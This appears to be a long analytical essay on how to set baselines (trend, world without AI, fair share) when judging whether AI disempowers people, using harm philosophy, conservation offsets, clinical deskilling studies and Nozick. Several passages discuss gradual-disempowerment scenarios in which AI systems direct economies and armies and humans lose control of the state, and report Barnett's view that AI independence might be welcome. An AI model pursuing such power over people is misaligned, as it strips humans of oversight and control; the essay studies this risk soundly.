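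The share also moves a good deal from year to year. It fell by 1.5 points between 2020 and 2021, so the 1-point gain in the first example could easily be noise. An assessor should say how far the share normally differs from its trend before treating a gap as a gain or a loss.

### Continuation or break

Whether a trend baseline shows a loss depends heavily on whether AI continues an earlier trend or breaks with it. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of present-day control also disagreed about this. One favoured the "continuation" view, seeing AI as the latest of many technologies that help turn money into influence by processing information and modelling people, as algorithmic trading and marketing already did. This participant contrasted that view with the view of David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, who would stress that things change once humans become redundant.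 The reply was that there is little trend to continue, since it goes back a couple of decades at most unless we count technology in general.

The argument for a break from the historical trend is that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can increasingly do both kinds of task, so displaced workers may have no better job to move into. They take this point from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who call it worker-replacing technological change.

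US data do not yet show mass redundancy. Hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose by 0.2 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while output rose by 2.3 per cent. People are working about as much as before but receiving a smaller share of the income. This fits a steeper version of the historical trend better than it fits mass redundancy, although the early years of a break from that trend might look the same.

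The two views lead to very different verdicts. In the earlier example, the share starts at 60 per cent and falls by 0.2 points a year. If AI merely continues that fall, the share reaches 56 per cent after 20 years and the trend baseline shows no loss. If the share instead follows the trend for ten years and then drops by 2 points a year once machines can do most jobs, it reaches 38 per cent after 20 years, 18 points below the baseline.

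A trend baseline is awkward for anyone who believes that AI is the latest stage of a long erosion of ordinary people's power, because it treats that erosion as normal. It works better for people who expect a break from the trend, but it gives them no early warning, since the two futures are identical until year ten. It also stops working if the assessor keeps updating the window, much as a baseline with a rolling date does. For example, a line fitted to years 10 to 20 falls by 2 points a year and gives a baseline of 18 per cent for year 30.

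Trends can also reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for extrapolating from current trends as if nobody would resist. In Jedlička's view, they include feedback that worsens disempowerment, such as wealth buying political power, but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. Jedlička is criticising forecasts of how much influence people will have, but the objection applies equally to the baseline. Between 1929 and 1970, US employees' share of income rose from 49.5 to 58.4 per cent. Someone who extended that trend in 1970 would have expected 70 per cent by 2024, 18 points more than the actual share.

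### Automation inside the trend

Past data already include the effects of automation and, in recent years, of AI itself, so extending the historical trend does not show what the world would be like without AI. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes recent productivity growth at least partly to AI adoption. A baseline that uses data through 2026 therefore includes some of AI's effects, and a comparison against it cannot detect those effects.

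The error could be large. Suppose that half of the 0.2-point annual fall comes from computerised capital, roughly the proportion that Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated for cheaper investment goods. Without that half, the share would fall by 0.1 points a year, and the baseline after 20 years would be 58 per cent instead of 56. An actual share of 57 per cent would then count as a loss of 1 point instead of a gain of 1 point. Most of that computerised capital was not AI, so this corrects for automation in general. Deciding which kinds of technology to remove is part of defining the no-AI baseline.

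Ending the window earlier keeps AI's effects out of the trend, but it also leaves out other events that would have happened without AI. A line fitted to the years before 2019, for example, does not reflect the pandemic.

### What a falling baseline excuses

Conservationists have dealt with this problem for decades. Many governments let a developer destroy habitat if the developer compensates with a "biodiversity offset", which means protecting or restoring habitat elsewhere. The usual aim is "no net loss", which has no clear meaning until someone specifies a baseline. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* (Bull, Gordon and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a fixed baseline, the known state of biodiversity at a past date, from a counterfactual, what would have happened without the intervention. If nature would have declined anyway, a policy can achieve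 no net loss relative to the counterfactual while wildlife keeps disappearing. The ecologist Martine Maron, in a statement from the University of Queensland (2018), said that many policies work this way and that for a threatened species the result "can be a disaster".

Suppose a developer clears 100 hectares of woodland and offers to protect another 300. The regulator assumes that unprotected woodland will shrink by a quarter over 20 years. On that assumption, the cleared site would have shrunk to 75 hectares anyway, so the developer has to offset only 75. Protecting the other site saves a quarter of its 300 hectares, which is also 75. The regulator therefore counts no net loss, even though the total woodland has fallen from 400 hectares to 300.

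If woodland was really shrinking by only 5 per cent over 20 years, the developer should have had to make up for the loss of 95 hectares, but protecting 300 hectares saved only 15. Saving 95 would have required protecting 1,900 hectares. The assumption of a steep decline helps the developer by reducing the loss it has to make up for and increasing the credit it gets for each protected hectare.

When an environmental offset is measured against a declining baseline, developers have a reason to exaggerate the decline, as Pannell Discussions' *437. Environmental offsets 5. Setting the baseline* (2025) points out. Maron, Bull and colleagues write in *Locking in loss* (2015) that the rates of decline assumed in Australia were often unrealistically high. They warn that an offset designed to match a declining baseline will maintain the decline if it works.

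A company that replaces its staff with AI has an incentive to argue that the jobs were disappearing anyway. If the labour share of income starts at 60 per cent and has been falling by 0.2 points a year, the baseline after 20 years is 56 per cent. If a regulator accepts a rate of 1 point a year instead, the baseline is 40 per cent, and a fall to 45 per cent counts as a gain of 5 points. Even if the estimate of 0.2 points is accurate, workers could lose a third of their share over a century without this counting as a loss.

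Conservationists have tried several remedies. One is to require a net gain. South Australia, for example, aims for offsets whose benefits exceed the damage by 10 per cent. Another is to use a fixed date as the baseline. The "nature positive" goal, for example, measures recovery from the state of biodiversity in 2020. A third is to exclude from the projected decline any losses that the policy is meant to control. For AI, this means removing job losses caused by AI from the trend before extending it. Otherwise, an industry that had been cutting 1,000 jobs a year could claim credit for cutting only 990.

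Pannell Discussions also suggests using evidence from similar places, such as an uncleared site in the same region, to cap the assumed rate of decline. The nearest equivalent for workers would be an occupation or region that has hardly adopted AI. This comparison is possible for a single trade but much harder for a whole country's labour share, because AI in one industry changes wages and prices in others.

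## A world without AI as the baseline

A trend baseline includes any effect AI has already had on the trend, and it leaves out shocks, such as a pandemic, that would have happened anyway. A no-AI baseline avoids both problems by comparing two versions of the world on the same date, one with AI and one without. If people have less influence in 2040 than they would have had without AI, AI accounts for the difference, because a pandemic that happens in both versions cancels out. But nobody can observe the version without AI, and people mean several different things by "without AI".

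### The counterfactual account of harm

The most popular account of harm in philosophy makes the same kind of comparison. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if the person would be better off in the closest possible world without the event than they actually are because of it. "Overall" means that we add up the event's good and bad effects. The closest possible world is the one most similar to ours in which the event does not happen.

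Replacing well-being with influence gives the baseline

B(G, t) = I′(G, t)

where I′(G, t) is the influence that group G has at time t in the closest world without e, and e is the development or use of AI. The loss due to AI is then I′(G, t) − I(G, t).

This baseline can handle a case that the status quo baseline could not, in which the territory's government drops a plan to give residents the vote because AI has made the government less dependent on them. If the residents would have been voting by now without AI, they have lost influence, whether or not the reform was already law.

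Critics say this confuses harming someone with failing to benefit them, as in the story of Batman keeping the golf clubs he meant to give Robin. Hanna accepts that Batman harms Robin, a verdict the critics find absurd. In the full version of the story, the Joker talks Batman into keeping the clubs. Hanna argues that the Joker harms Robin, if only slightly, and does so only by changing Batman's mind, so Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too. But the verdict depends heavily on how firm the original plan was. If Batman would probably have kept the clubs anyway, Robin doesn't get them in the closest world either. Someone assessing the territory's case would similarly have to ask whether the government would have held the vote or found another reason to cancel it.

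### Four worlds without AI

Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, argues that comparisons between what happened and what would have happened depend on context, as counterfactual statements usually do. The phrase "without AI" can refer to at least four different worlds.

One baseline is a world in which nobody ever built AI. The assessor has to decide how much technology to remove. Removing only the chatbots released since 2022 leaves search engines and spam filters in place, while removing all machine learning takes away most of those too.

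In another version of this baseline, AI stops today. If developers only stop building new systems, people keep the chatbots they have. If someone also switches off the existing systems, people could be worse off than if AI had never existed, because they have let their old ways of working lapse. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated accounting system, which did not use AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

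A much smaller change is to remove one developer or adopter and leave everyone else's AI in place. This is the relevant baseline for a company deciding whether to release a model or a worker deciding whether to use one.

The last possibility is a world in which people developed AI as well as they feasibly could have. This baseline removes the mistakes people made with AI but is not literally a world without AI, since it keeps the technology.

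Consider a group that has 50 units of influence today and will have 60 in 2040. The figures for the alternative worlds are invented.

| Alternative world | Influence there in 2040 | Verdict on the group's actual 60 |
|---|---|---|
| AI never built | 45 | Gain of 15 |
| New development halted today | 55 | Gain of 5 |
| One developer fewer | 60 | No difference |
| AI developed as well as feasible | 90 | Loss of 30 |

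All four verdicts concern the same people in the same year, and they don't contradict each other. Contrastivist philosophers think all claims of harm work like this, with an act being harmful only compared with a particular alternative. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, objects that almost any act then counts as a harm compared with something. For example, giving a needy person 100 dollars would be a harm compared with giving 200. This objection is serious for a theory of harm but less serious for claims about disempowerment, which are incomplete without a stated baseline anyway.

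### Lost potential

Writers on existential risk who refer to "lost potential" use as their baseline the world in which people develop AI as well as is feasible. Bales quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who includes among existential risks events that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

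Potential in this sense depends on which futures remain open. Ord leaves the measure undecided but mentions two options. One is the value of the best future humanity could still reach. The other is the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible policy from now on, which partly accounts for how hard each future is to reach. Neither option uses a world without AI as the baseline, because that world would also lack whatever good AI could do.

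People can therefore lose most of their potential while their influence grows. If good decisions about AI would have let people direct 1,000 times today's resources, but they permanently direct only twice today's, their influence has doubled and they have still lost 99.8 per cent of what they could have had. Kulveit and colleagues have this kind of loss in mind when they describe a booming economy that people no longer direct.

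Humans can still be disempowered without humanity's potential being lost. A shortfall that people could later make up is a loss of influence but not an existential catastrophe, since the better future is still possible. Bostrom's definition also covers intelligent life in general, and Ord counts any new kinds of moral agent that humanity gives rise to. If AI systems of that kind built a magnificent civilisation in which humans had no say, humans would be disempowered, but the potential might survive.

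The main weakness of this baseline is that "feasible" can mean almost anything. The 90 in the table might depend on every major government cooperating. If the assessor assumes only that one developer is more careful, the figure might be 62 and the loss 2 instead of 30. Nearly every real outcome also falls short of the best feasible one, so nearly every outcome counts as disempowerment under this baseline. Immerman describes a similar problem, in which someone cheers up a sad friend with kind words but would otherwise have taken the friend out for a meal, which would have cheered them up even more. It would be absurd to say that the kind words harmed the friend. By the same reasoning, a developer that doubles people's influence has not taken any away just because it could have tripled it.

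### When removing one developer changes nothing

Suppose developers A and B each release a system that lets employers replace their staff. Either system alone would cut the workers' influence from 50 to 30, and the other adds nothing. Writing in brackets which developers release their systems:

I(neither) = 50

I(A) = I(B) = I(A and B) = 30

To find the harm done by A, we remove A and leave B in place. The workers' influence is still 30, so the difference is I(B) − I(A and B) = 0. The same calculation gives zero for B. If we remove both, the difference is I(neither) − I(A and B) = 20. The workers have lost 20 units of influence, but when we remove one developer at a time, we find no harm from either.

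Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, a closely related problem, only A releases a system, but B has one ready and would have released it if A had not. Here too, removing A does not change the outcome. One example is the city that would have bought an equivalent planning system from a rival firm the same week. Immerman reports that some philosophers think preemption is a serious enough problem to abandon the counterfactual account, and that one of them, Ben Bradley, would stop using the concept of harm in moral theory.

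One reply, suggested by Derek Parfit and later developed by Neil Feit, is to judge the acts together. A and B together reduce the workers' influence by 20 units, even though neither does so alone. To avoid blaming bystanders, we look for the smallest group whose restraint would have spared the workers. Removing A, B and a local bakery also brings influence back to 50, but removing A and B is enough, so the bakery is not part of the group. Preemption is more awkward because B released nothing, so the group that did the harm would have to include a company that merely stood ready.

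Immerman proposes a different comparison, the "worse than nothing" account, on which you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing at all. This works well when the same agent would otherwise have done something worse. In the standard example, Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher, but would have dismembered him if Knight had not applied what he learned in anger management. The choking leaves the philosopher better off than dismemberment would have, but much worse off than if Knight had left him alone, so on this account it harms him.

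The account helps less when the alternative comes from someone else. If A does nothing, B's system still cuts the workers' influence to 30, so on this account A has not harmed them. Immerman accepts the parallel verdict about a gangster who kills a politician whom a rival would otherwise have killed. For cases with several agents, Immerman suggests also asking whether their acts together were harmful, compared with what would have happened if none of them had done anything. That gives the right answer for the workers, but it is joint assessment again, with doing nothing as each agent's alternative.

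Risberg and Johansson (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, also object that the account fails when an agent performs several acts at once, as AI companies constantly do. A company might sell automation software to employers while giving their workers a free legal assistant, and it is unclear whether "doing nothing" means withholding only the software or withholding both.

On causal accounts such as Zhou's, an event is harmful if it caused the loss, whether or not the victim would otherwise have been better off. This works well for preemption, since A's release caused the loss while B's system sat unused. The result is less clear for overdetermination, because philosophers disagree over whether each of two sufficient causes is a cause or only the two together. Causal accounts can also count a rescue as harmful. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman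 gives the example of someone who pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car. The push skins the pedestrian's knee but helps overall. The same is true of a firm that automates half its jobs to avoid a bankruptcy that would have destroyed them all.

Competition between many firms makes these problems harder. Imagine an industry of 100 firms in which strikes stop working once 60 firms have replaced their staff with AI, and workers' influence then falls from 50 to 30. All 100 firms replace their staff. At least 41 would have had to hold back to prevent the fall, so no single firm makes a difference. Every firm belongs to some group of 41, so joint assessment correctly shows that the industry reduced workers' influence by 20 units and that every firm took part. It does not show how to divide the responsibility, a question Immerman also leaves open. A causal account can at least identify which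 firm dismissed which workers, but it still has to explain how 100 firms' separate dismissals caused one collapse in bargaining power.

Joint assessment seems the best of these replies for judging whether AI has disempowered workers, because that claim is about the combined effect. The one-firm comparison is still useful to a manager who controls only one firm. Holding back at that firm alone would not restore the workers' influence, although a legislature could restore it by regulating all 100 firms.

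### When the alternative is worse

A no-AI baseline can also be low because people would have lost influence even without AI. Suppose that without AI, pensions and care in an ageing country would absorb almost all public money by 2050. Elected governments would have little left to decide, and voters' influence would fall from 50 units to 20. If AI does much of the care work, their influence falls only to 35. Relative to the no-AI baseline, AI has empowered voters by 15 units, even though they have 15 fewer than they have today.

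War and disease could have the same effect, but the assessor has to check whether they belong in the world without AI. In the paper on baselines, Immerman argues that a good baseline should hold external factors constant, just as medical researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones who have the same disease. A factor is external if the event being judged did not cause it and it would have been there anyway. Ageing is external, but a war between two states over AI chips is not, and neither is a pandemic that someone started with a virus designed by AI. Including either in the world without AI would make AI look better by comparing its effects with a disaster it had helped to cause.

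Immerman also argues that a baseline should replace the event with something that neither helps nor harms the person. Suppose a government hands the powers of elected councils to an AI planning system, cutting citizens' influence from 50 units to 30, and says that it would otherwise have imposed martial law, which would have cut it to 10. Citizens have 20 more units of influence than they would under martial law, but 20 fewer than if the government had left the councils alone. The second comparison is better here because the government itself would have imposed martial law.

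AI developers sometimes argue that if they do not build a system, a less careful rival will. Because the threat comes from someone else, the developer looks more like the person who pushes the pedestrian out of the way than like Bobby Knight. But the rival can make the same argument. Each then treats the other's system as an external factor and concludes that its own system makes people better off, even though people lose influence to both. Judging the developers together avoids this mistake. Developers also have an incentive to make the world without AI sound bleak, since this makes their own record look better. Environmental offsets create a similar incentive.

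### Estimating a world nobody can observe

Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without a treatment by running a randomised trial, which gives the treatment to some people and withholds it from others. This works less well for AI because the people who don't receive it still live in a world where AI is widely used.

Suppose translators earned 100 units each before AI drove down the price of translation. Researchers then give an AI tool to a random half of a group of translators. Those with the tool earn 60 units and those without it earn 45, so the trial correctly measures the benefit of having the tool as 15 units. But compared with a world where nobody built AI, translators with the tool have lost 40 units and those without it have lost 55. The trial measures only the effect of having the tool once AI exists, which is positive even though AI has lowered the earnings of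 both groups.

Comparing everyone's earnings before and after AI would capture the fall in prices, but it would also include the effects of any recession or change in trade at the same time. Comparing early-adopting countries with late ones fails if translators in both sell to the same customers. For a whole economy, researchers therefore have to model the world without AI, and the result depends on the model's assumptions. They can approximate that world much more closely for a single skill in a few workplaces.

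The best-known attempt concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps, which was on for some days and off for others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without it in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

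That share fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the 734 examinations with the tool switched on.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool, so something else could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed up capacity, and the centres did almost twice as many of the studied examinations in the second period as in the first. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical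 reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after exposure to AI, and lists seasonal variation as one possible explanation for the fall.

Budzyń and colleagues also point out a consequence for earlier trials of these tools, which compared AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones and treated the unaided ones as normal care. If regular use of AI makes doctors worse without it, the unaided examinations no longer show how doctors would perform in a world without AI, and part of the tool's apparent benefit comes from the decline in doctors' unaided performance.

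More recent work on colonoscopy is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI tool. Among less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the tool and was 36.3 per cent afterwards, which was not significantly different from the start. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent with the tool and 27.2 per cent afterwards, with no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in a medical journal, describes a three-year study at one centre by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who were already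 good at finding adenomas improved. However, the study team included developers of the AI system.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may fade once the tool is gone. But the Norwegian study had no separate control group either. Each doctor served as their own control, and the less experienced ones had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

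Randomised experiments with control groups do find a loss in unaided performance, but on simpler tasks and over minutes instead of months. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who never had the assistant. That gap was probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by using the AI. A second experiment, with 585 participants, fixed this with an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent.

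In the second experiment, most people in the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, and they did worse on the final problems than those who had asked for hints. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference may not be an effect of the AI. The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone. Scientific American also reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a coding task. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one.

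These experiments measure what people can do without AI, which is only one of the possible comparisons. The Polish figures give three.

| Comparison | Adenoma detection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool now, against before it arrived | 22.4% against 28.4% | 6 points lower |
| With the tool now, against before it arrived | 25.3% against 28.4% | About 3 points lower |
| With the tool now, against without it now | 25.3% against 22.4% | About 3 points higher |

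With samples of this size, either of the 3-point differences could be due to chance. If both are real, each compares the present with a different world without AI. If the hospitals had never bought the tool, the doctors would presumably still be finding adenomas in about 28 per cent of examinations, so the tool has reduced their ability to protect patients. If someone switched it off today, they would find adenomas in only 22 per cent, so compared with that world the tool is a gain. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, by contrast, had a higher detection rate with the tool than before they had it.

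Which comparison matters for influence depends largely on who controls the tool. Sharma and colleagues' example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation device works because the device is nearly always available. A doctor whose hospital can rely on the detection tool is in much the same position. But if the supplier can withdraw the tool or triple its price, the doctor's fallback is a detection rate of 22 per cent, and the supplier has more bargaining power than it would if the fallback were still 28 per cent.

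## A fair share of influence as the baseline

A person born into slavery has never had any influence to lose. If AI leaves them as powerless as before, a status quo baseline shows no loss. If they would have been just as powerless without AI, a no-AI baseline shows none either. A fair-share baseline does show a shortfall, because it compares the influence people have with the influence they are owed. In the notation used so far,

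B(G, t) = F(G, t)

where F(G, t) is the influence that group G is owed at time t. Philosophers call this kind of baseline "moralised", because nobody can fill it in without making a moral judgement. An assessor doesn't need an earlier measurement or a model of another world, but does need a view about what people are owed.

### Threats, offers and the slave owner

The idea comes from the philosophy of coercion, mainly Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Nozick wanted to separate threats from offers. Roughly, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Both definitions need a baseline against which to judge worse and better. When a robber demands money at gunpoint, the choice of baseline makes no difference, because people normally aren't shot and also have a right not to be.

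Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* describes Nozick's best-known example of a case where the choice of baseline does matter. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs a task. The proposal is an offer compared with the usual course of events, in which the slave would be beaten anyway, but it is a threat compared with what morality requires, which is that nobody beat or own the slave.

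Nozick chose between the two baselines by using whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one that morality requires, so the proposal is a threat. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which the rule selects the usual course of events instead. A drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. If morality requires the supplier to sell no drugs, the addict prefers the usual course of events, so the proposal is again a threat.

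Nozick's rule, which sets the baseline by what the affected person prefers, works badly for influence. A dictator prefers the status quo to a fair share, so under this rule giving his subjects the vote would count as disempowering him. A fair-share baseline has to rest on a moral argument about what people are owed, regardless of what they prefer.

In an essay for the Denver University Law Review's *Symposium on Coercion* (1997), the political philosopher Alan Wertheimer developed the moralised baseline further. He says that a proposer threatens to put you below this baseline if refusing means that the proposer will violate your rights or fail in an obligation to you. Suppose that you are drowning and the only person nearby will rescue you for $10,000. Accepting makes you much better off than you are now. But if the rescuer has a duty to save you for free, they are threatening to leave you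 worse off than you should be unless you pay. Conversely, an employer who will go bankrupt without a pay cut may ask a worker to accept less, which would leave the worker worse off than now but may not violate anyone's rights.

A course handout on Wertheimer's work, *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), lists a third way to set the baseline, by how the proposal feels to the recipient. This would be a poor guide to disempowerment, because people who grow up without a vote may feel that having no vote is normal.

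Wertheimer also distinguishes between what society owes a person and what a particular party owes them. Suppose a town's residents are owed a say in how the town is run, and the council has never given them one. A company does not come to owe the residents a vote by selling the council software for scheduling buses. The residents have less influence than they are owed, but the company did not necessarily cause the shortfall.

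### What people might be owed

Suppose 100 people live in a region with 1,000 units of influence. Ten of them own an AI company and together hold 900 units. The other 90 hold 100 units, a little over one each. The owners became rich by selling services that their neighbours freely chose to buy. Whether the 90 are disempowered, and by how much, depends on how much influence they are owed.

The simplest answer is an equal share per person. Each resident is owed 10 units, so the 90 are owed 900 and are 800 short. Equality is most natural for votes, and some formal measures, such as the mathematician Jobst Heitzig's metric of human power, build in a similar concern for fairness. But a final distribution can leave out facts that matter to fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* compares two ways of dividing income among three people. In one they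 receive 12, 10 and 9, and in the other 20, 8 and 8. The first is more equal, but it looks much less fair once we learn that the first person has to work for the other two, almost as a slave, for one week every month. Under the second, that person is free.

A second possibility is that people are owed influence in proportion to how much decisions affect them. If the 90 depend on the company for their jobs and water, they might bear 95 per cent of the effects of the region's decisions. They would then be owed 950 units, 850 more than they have. On this view, people can become disempowered without losing any influence, because other people's decisions start to affect them more. A company's choice of which AI model to build might once have affected only its customers. If the same choice later determines whether millions of people have work, those people are owed a say in it. The drawback is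 that somebody has to measure the effects, and people will disagree about which ones count. A neighbour who merely dislikes the look of a data centre is affected by it, but perhaps not in a way that should entitle them to a vote.

People might instead be owed enough influence to live as equals, so that nobody can push them around. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticizes employers' power on these grounds. She objects that the power is arbitrary and unaccountable, which is a complaint about the relationship between workers and bosses rather than the size of anyone's share. Bales notes that, on one understanding of domination, those who are able to control people illegitimately dominate them even if they never use that ability, and that very capable AI systems in charge of armies and economies would plausibly have it.

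Suppose 3 units each would be enough for the 90 to organise, go to court and refuse the owners' demands. They would then be owed 270 units, 170 more than they have. Unlike a fixed minimum, the amount each person needs depends on how much power others have. Three units each might be enough against owners with 900 units but far too little against owners with 9,000.

Nozick gave a very different answer in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. On his view, people are owed whatever they acquired by fairly taking something unowned, through a fair transfer, or as repair for an earlier injustice, and no pattern of shares is fair or unfair in itself. In his example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, which makes him $250,000 richer. Nozick argues that this result is just if the fans had a right to their money and chose to spend it this way. The AI company's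 owners also became rich through voluntary sales, so on this view the 90 are owed the 100 units they already have. The same reasoning applies to people who voluntarily hand their decisions over to AI systems.

John Rawls, whose theory of justice was Nozick's main target, replied that people are entitled only to what they earn under a publicly known system that includes taxes. On this view, taxing Chamberlain's windfall takes nothing he had a right to keep. If Rawls is right, the company's owners aren't entitled to all 900 units just because its sales were voluntary.

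| What the 90 are owed | Units owed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share per person | 900 | 800 |
| A share in proportion to how decisions affect them | 950 | 850 |
| Enough to live as equals | 270 | 170 |
| Whatever they have justly acquired | 100 | None |

### The world where nobody owned the resource

Nozick did put one limit on what people may acquire. John Locke had argued that someone who takes unowned land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick turned this condition, known as the Lockean proviso, into a comparison of welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others have a complaint if the acquisition leaves them worse off overall. Nozick's account of what people are owed therefore includes a counterfactual baseline, which he never fully specified but which seems to be roughly how well off they would have been if natural resources had stayed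 unowned.

Suppose a company takes over a river to cool its data centres. If nobody owned the river, each local resident would have 5 units of welfare. The residents can no longer use the river, but cheap AI services raise each resident's welfare to 8, so they have no complaint under the proviso. If their welfare had fallen to 4 instead, the company would owe each of them compensation worth 1 unit, but it could still keep the river.

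This baseline is very low, because people would be poor in a world where nobody could own natural resources. Nozick thought that market economies easily satisfy it. The baseline also measures welfare instead of influence, so people who live comfortably on what AI produces but decide nothing would have no complaint under the proviso. Kulveit and colleagues regard almost the same situation as an enormous loss.

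Nozick's theory can still be demanding where there has been past injustice. He accepted that much existing property has a history of murder, plunder, enslavement or fraud, and suggested that governments might have to make rough payments to groups who are probably worse off as a result. If the AI company had built its business on stolen land, for example, the 90 might be owed much more than 100 units. An assessor would have to know how everyone acquired their holdings, which is close to impossible for a whole economy.

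### The decline of the aristocracy

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that a group's loss of relative power is not always regrettable. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he pointed out that European aristocrats lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and that few people think this was bad. One reason is that economic growth can make everyone richer, so individual aristocrats did not have to become worse off as their class declined. The second is that other people mattered too, and industrialisation benefited most of them.

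Barnett thinks both reasons could apply to AI. Humans could trade with AI systems that have different goals, and both sides could gain. AI systems might also be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. In that case, it would be a mistake to judge the future only by how much power humans keep. Barnett compares AI systems to children, who grow up to pursue their own goals and whose independence most parents welcome.

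A fair-share baseline explains why the aristocrats' loss seems acceptable. Suppose they made up 1 per cent of the population and their share of influence fell from 50 per cent to 10. Against a status quo baseline, they have lost 40 percentage points. But an equal share would be 1 per cent, so they still have ten times their fair share and are not disempowered. For the analogy to cover humans and AI, humans must also have more than their fair share today, which is possible only if someone else is entitled to some of the influence humans now have.

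The history is less simple than the analogy suggests, because the wealth of Britain's hereditary peers did not seriously decline until the Second World War, when Britain had been an industrial country for about a century. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) tracks their wealth using probate records, which give the value of dead people's estates. The records show no fall during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, either in absolute terms or relative to other people's wealth, although historians had often traced the peers' decline to falling land values from the 1870s and to habits such as lavish spending and a disdain for commerce.

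Older landed peers and newer peers from business backgrounds started with very different fortunes, but the gap between them disappeared over time. The study takes this as a sign that the main causes of the decline in peers' fortunes lay outside the aristocracy, in post-war politics and taxation. If so, their fortunes shrank because other people gained enough political power to tax them, not because of industrial growth alone. The study attributes much of the peers' loss of political influence to the rise of new parties and to the limits that Parliament began imposing on the House of Lords in 1911. This precedent is a reason to doubt that humans would keep their wealth after losing control of the state.

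In another respect, the records support Barnett. The value of peers' estates had begun to recover by the 1980s, and it returned to Victorian levels when adjusted for inflation, though not relative to other people's wealth. This fits the claim that a class can decline without its members becoming poor.

Probate values are an imperfect guide because they leave out wealth held in family settlements, and the rich increasingly used trusts from the 1910s and 1920s. The economic historian Neil Cummins estimates that hidden wealth accounts for 20 to 32 per cent of the apparent decline among the richest Britons up to 1992. Changes in membership also affect the average, and between the wars the wealth of newly titled businessmen masked a decline among other peers. A measure of "human" wealth could similarly hide most people's losses if a few owners of AI companies became rich enough.

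### What humans could trade, and who would protect them

One reader asked Barnett what humans could offer AI systems once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that people could still own land, businesses and investments. Retired people already live well on savings, investments and government welfare. The reader replied that this works only if humans earn at least as good a return on their capital as AI systems do, which Christiano's strategy-stealing argument also requires. The reader added that very capable systems would probably be better investors.

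*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives some reasons to expect people to do better than this. Well-behaved AI systems could invest on their owners' behalf, which would remove much of the difference in skill. AI systems' wages might fall to the cost of running the systems, since it is easy to build more computers and run more copies. If AI systems did earn a lot, humans could tax that income at more than 50 per cent. But this would require humans to still control the government, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

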